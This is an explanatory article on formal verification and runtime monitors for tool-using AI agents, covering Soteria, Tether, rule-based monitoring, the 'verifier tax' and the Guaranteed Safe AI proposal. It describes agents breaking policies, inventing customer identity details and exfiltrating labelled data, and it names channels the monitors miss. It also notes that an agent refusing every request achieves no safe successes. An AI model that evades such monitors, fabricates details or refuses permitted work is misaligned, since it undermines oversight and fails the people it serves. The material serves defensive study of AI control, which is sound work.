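In one example, a plan to cancel a reservation checks that the customer booked within the past 24 hours but does not check whether any of the flights have already departed. Dafny rejects the plan, and the agent gets an error message and up to eight chances to repair it. Checking a plan in advance can also enforce some requirements that blocking actions cannot. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, the verifier can check that every complete path through the plan includes that step.

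The agent may still depart from its plan, so the monitor checks every call. If it blocks one, the plan shows the agent which steps are still available.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. A language model drafted the formal rules from the written policies, and people then checked them clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 98 rules. The table shows the results for the strongest model and one of the smaller ones.

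| Tasks | Model | Completed, no guard | Completed without a violation, no guard | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Files and documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
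| Files and documents | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, but this gives little new information because He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces. While auditing the results, they also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones, so the rules still contained specification errors after people had checked them.

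The completion rates are more informative. In the retail tasks, the unguarded Opus agent often gathered everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It completed far more tasks when it had a plan that showed which change to make. But in the file tasks, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. More than half of its unguarded completions had broken a rule, so whether the drop is a real loss depends on how much those rules matter.

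The monitor improved safety more than plan verification did. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, plan verification reduced violations only from 13 to 10 because the agent did not always follow its plan, and the monitor prevented the remaining 10.

The advantage over simpler monitors is also less certain than the table suggests. In five repeated runs with only three chances to repair each plan, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50.8% on the airline tasks with Soteria and 48.0% with an existing rule-based monitor. That difference could be due to chance. Planning also adds cost. An airline task with Opus cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard.

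### When a call does not show its effects

Soteria relies on tools whose effects are known in advance. A coding agent can run any command on a computer, and one short command may start a script that reads hundreds of files and sends data to another machine. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, deal with this by running the command before deciding whether to accept it:

1. Run the command in a disposable copy of the file system, record its requests to the operating system and hold back its network traffic.
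2. Translate the recording into a list of simple actions, such as "copy file A to file B" or "upload file B to this address".
3. Release a network request only if the policy permits every action so far, and keep the changes to files only if it permits the whole command.

The policy attaches labels such as "public" or "sensitive" to files, and the labels follow the data. Suppose an agent may upload a public status report but not a sensitive list of servers. It uploads the report, then copies the server list over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because the report file now carries the label "sensitive".

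Working out exactly where data went is impossible in general, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This can cause false alarms, much as the slightly oversized boxes in reachability analysis do.

The policy in the tests has 24 rules, and a reader could easily miss a gap between two of them. Sistla and colleagues therefore wrote seven invariants that the rules together should guarantee. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's working memory. Another is that sensitive data can reach only the local machine and the services that belong to the task. A language model wrote proofs that the invariants hold for every sequence of permitted actions, however long, and Lean checked the proofs.

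The proofs cover the simple actions in step 2. Nobody has proved that the translation from operating-system requests to those actions is complete. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and a hostile agent. The tests exposed some gaps, which they then closed.

In recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). A commercial monitor based on a language model caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. Given Tether's policy, the monitor stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%).

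These figures probably overstate Tether's performance, because its designers refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. Attacks are also much rarer in ordinary use than in the benchmarks. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would produce about 47 false alarms for every attack.

The 344 attacks exclude those that use databases or programs left running in the background, although a stricter policy could block those channels altogether. Rules about where data may go also can't stop an agent from making a harmful change to a file it has permission to edit, because detecting the harm depends on what the change means. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require a judgement about content.

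### Rules need a good record

Both systems keep their own record of what the agent did. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a formal monitor on the records that existing security benchmarks provide, replaying old runs without running any agent. Each of its five general rules required approval before a risky action, such as deleting data or sending money.

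The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in one benchmark and 70.1% of the successful attacks in another. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), far too many for a system that blocks actions automatically.

The fault was mostly in the records. In the benchmark with the harmless runs, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so no one can approve an action, and the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. In a third collection of runs, where agents must ask customers before changing anything, 52.5% of the records contained a clear approval before the change.

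A more specific rule worked better for banking tasks. Kekatos and colleagues flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the customer's account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. Like the refund rule, this one depends on where a value came from. A forged entry can make an unknown recipient look familiar, so the monitor should rely only on details returned by a lookup the agent actually made. In the tests, this stricter version stopped the forgery without adding false alarms or missing more attacks.

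Kekatos and colleagues propose that every record contain twelve items, including the time, the data source, the approval, and the state before and after the action. Software can easily store these items, but an approval can be recorded only if someone had a chance to give it.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

Blocking a bad tool call helps only if the agent can then do something useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, distinguishes between the safety of single actions and the safety of whole tasks. An action is safe if it breaks no rule. A task counts as a safe success only if the agent completes it correctly without breaking any rule.

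An agent can take only safe actions and still fail at its task. One that refuses every request has no safe successes. Another could make only permitted calls and leave a passenger stranded, if it properly cancels their flight and then finds no seat on a later one.

The review's main evidence is that a checker blocked 94% of forbidden actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and list it among their findings as a reduction in safe successes. The original experiment, reported in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), does not show such a reduction.

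| Model and task | Success, no checker | Safe success, no checker | Success, with checker | Safe success, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe successes were already close to zero without the checker, and overall success barely changed with it. The clear drawback was extra computation, since the guarded agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. In the experiment, blocking rarely turned an unsafe attempt into a safe success. After an intervention, the agents completed 6% to 26% of tasks.

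The result is also weak evidence about formal monitors. Both models were small, and the checker was the same language model as the agent, in a different role. Most violations came from agents that invented identity details instead of asking the customer for them. A text-based checker has trouble detecting this, but a formal rule like the one for refunds could require every customer number to come from an earlier lookup. Sah and colleagues recommend a check of that kind. Dantas and colleagues rate the finding at their lowest level of certainty because it rests on one study in a narrow setting.

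Other results suggest that the loss can be avoided if the system helps the agent find a permitted alternative. Soteria's plans do this for whole tasks. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which makes the language model generate a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

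Longer tasks are harder to cover. According to the review, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software project may require hundreds. Many agents also choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to verify in advance.

### A proposal for far more capable systems

All of these systems enforce rules about what an agent does. A more ambitious proposal is to guarantee what happens as a result, even for AI systems much more capable than people. David Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

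- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its environment;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or another strong assurance, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee has the same conditional form as those for pendulums and trains, with "world model" in place of "environment model". It may also be a limit on the probability of harm, as with probabilistic shields. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, if possible, to include a margin for the unknown.

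The proposal requires a model detailed enough for the specification and the setting where people use the system, not a model of the whole world. A verified limit on insulin doses, for example, does not need a model of traffic.

Narrow deployment is also a way to benefit from an open-ended system without letting it act freely. People could ask a very capable AI system to design a controller for a water tank, verify the controller, and run only that. The controller would be small enough to verify, even if the system that designed it were not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists turning part of what a learned system knows into verified code as a research direction. It also acknowledges that some abilities may never fit into a short program. A physicist, for example, could usually write a program to steer a rocket, but could not write down exactly how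 to recognize their own mother.

The proponents' best argument is that people could get trustworthy guarantees from AI systems they don't trust. A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. If a small, reliable program checks every step, it will reject a wrong proof whether it came from a mathematician or from an AI system with bad intentions.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes some early work in this direction, using a network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a Python program, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example but concludes from this approach that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without a quantitative safety bound, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without one.

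### What happened to the programme built on it

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known attempt to put the proposal into practice. The original plan for its Safeguarded AI programme included tools for writing models, specifications and proofs (Technical Area 1) and the machine learning needed to use them with frontier AI (Technical Area 2). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists the Technical Area 2 call for a general-purpose workflow as cancelled.

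In an interview, ARIA (2025) said the programme would probably have selected no team for the main phase of that work. The programme's leaders had come to expect ordinary progress in AI to soon supply many of the abilities they had planned to fund. In its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, ARIA moves the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the tools. The programme had also hoped for timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper", a process that lets an AI system's output through only after verification. According to the thesis, ARIA changed course partly because it now considers such agreement less likely, and it has turned to making society more resilient.

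According to ARIA's programme page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. In both fields, much of the environment is software or circuitry that people designed, so an exact model is much easier to obtain than for a patient or a city street.

ARIA stopped the work before anyone had tried the original idea, so the change of course doesn't show that the idea failed. The programme also hasn't produced a guarantee for an open-ended agent. Its new direction suggests that its leaders expect writing models and specifications to be a bigger obstacle than finding proofs.

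### The case against

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the world model is the weak point. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules that a verifier could use. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees in the real world. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed them.

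The failure of the glucose guarantee in a more realistic simulator supports this, and even that simulator is far simpler than a person. An AI system that advises millions of people would need a model of how they respond to advice, and no equations describe that the way equations of motion describe a physical system.

A proof can use a cautious model instead of an exact one. Shields for robot arms, for example, are designed assuming only a top speed for a person's hand. This works when a simple limit is both true and tight enough to be useful. It is hard to think of a similar limit on what a person might do after reading a message, and a proof that allowed for almost any reaction would permit almost no messages.

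A separate difficulty is that "the system does no harm" is not a precise specification, unlike "the arm is at rest before contact". Harm includes injury, financial loss, deception and many things that people would recognize only after they happened, so no list is sure to include them all. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental and not just practical. One of the paper's results is that even simplified forms of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This concerns the worst cases, however, and solvers such as Z3 often succeed on practical problems of that kind.

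Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal methods and wants them in a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. The evidence from tool-using agents supports that position. Tether's proofs about data flow are useful, and would be misleading only if someone presented them as proof that a coding agent is safe.

### What gets easier when AI writes the proofs

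The two sides disagree less if one asks how to check whether each part of a guarantee is right. AI systems can produce many candidates for any part, which helps most where a machine can reliably reject the bad ones.

| Part | What decides whether it is right | How much AI-written proofs help |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A proof checker | A great deal |
| Controller, program or plan | The proof | A great deal |
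| Specification | What people need | With drafts and examples, but not with the decision |
| Environment model | Measurements | By making richer models usable |
| Data the system receives | An independent source | Hardly at all |

The proponents are right about the first two rows. Language models can now do much of the kind of work that made the ACAS X proof slow. Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro, a tool based on language models, produced correct proofs for 86% of the problems in a benchmark, and Sistla and colleagues used a language model for all seven of Tether's invariants. An AI system might also find a short invariant for a machine with too many variables for a grid. But it cannot prove a false statement, so an unsafe controller will still need repair.

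Making proofs easier to produce also weakens the objection that complicated models are too hard to verify. If an AI system could extend Singh and colleagues' glucose proof to the more realistic simulator, the guarantee would account for the slow absorption of insulin. The proof would still depend on a measurement of the patient's sensitivity to insulin. More capable AI could help design the measurements and fit the model, but the fitted model would rest on evidence and can turn out to be wrong after the proof is finished.

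It is less clear where specifications fit. Language models already draft them, as they did for Soteria. But Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. Its translations followed the language's rules 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These are old models, and current ones may do much better. But the test could measure meaning only because a correct formal version of each problem already existed for comparison. An airline formalizing its refund policy for the first time has no such version.

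AI can still make a draft easier to judge by looking for its surprising consequences. For example, it might point out that the refund rule permits two refunds for one reservation, add a limit of one, and prove that no run can exceed it. But if the first refund was too small, the limit would block a second refund for the difference, and only the airline can decide whether it should.
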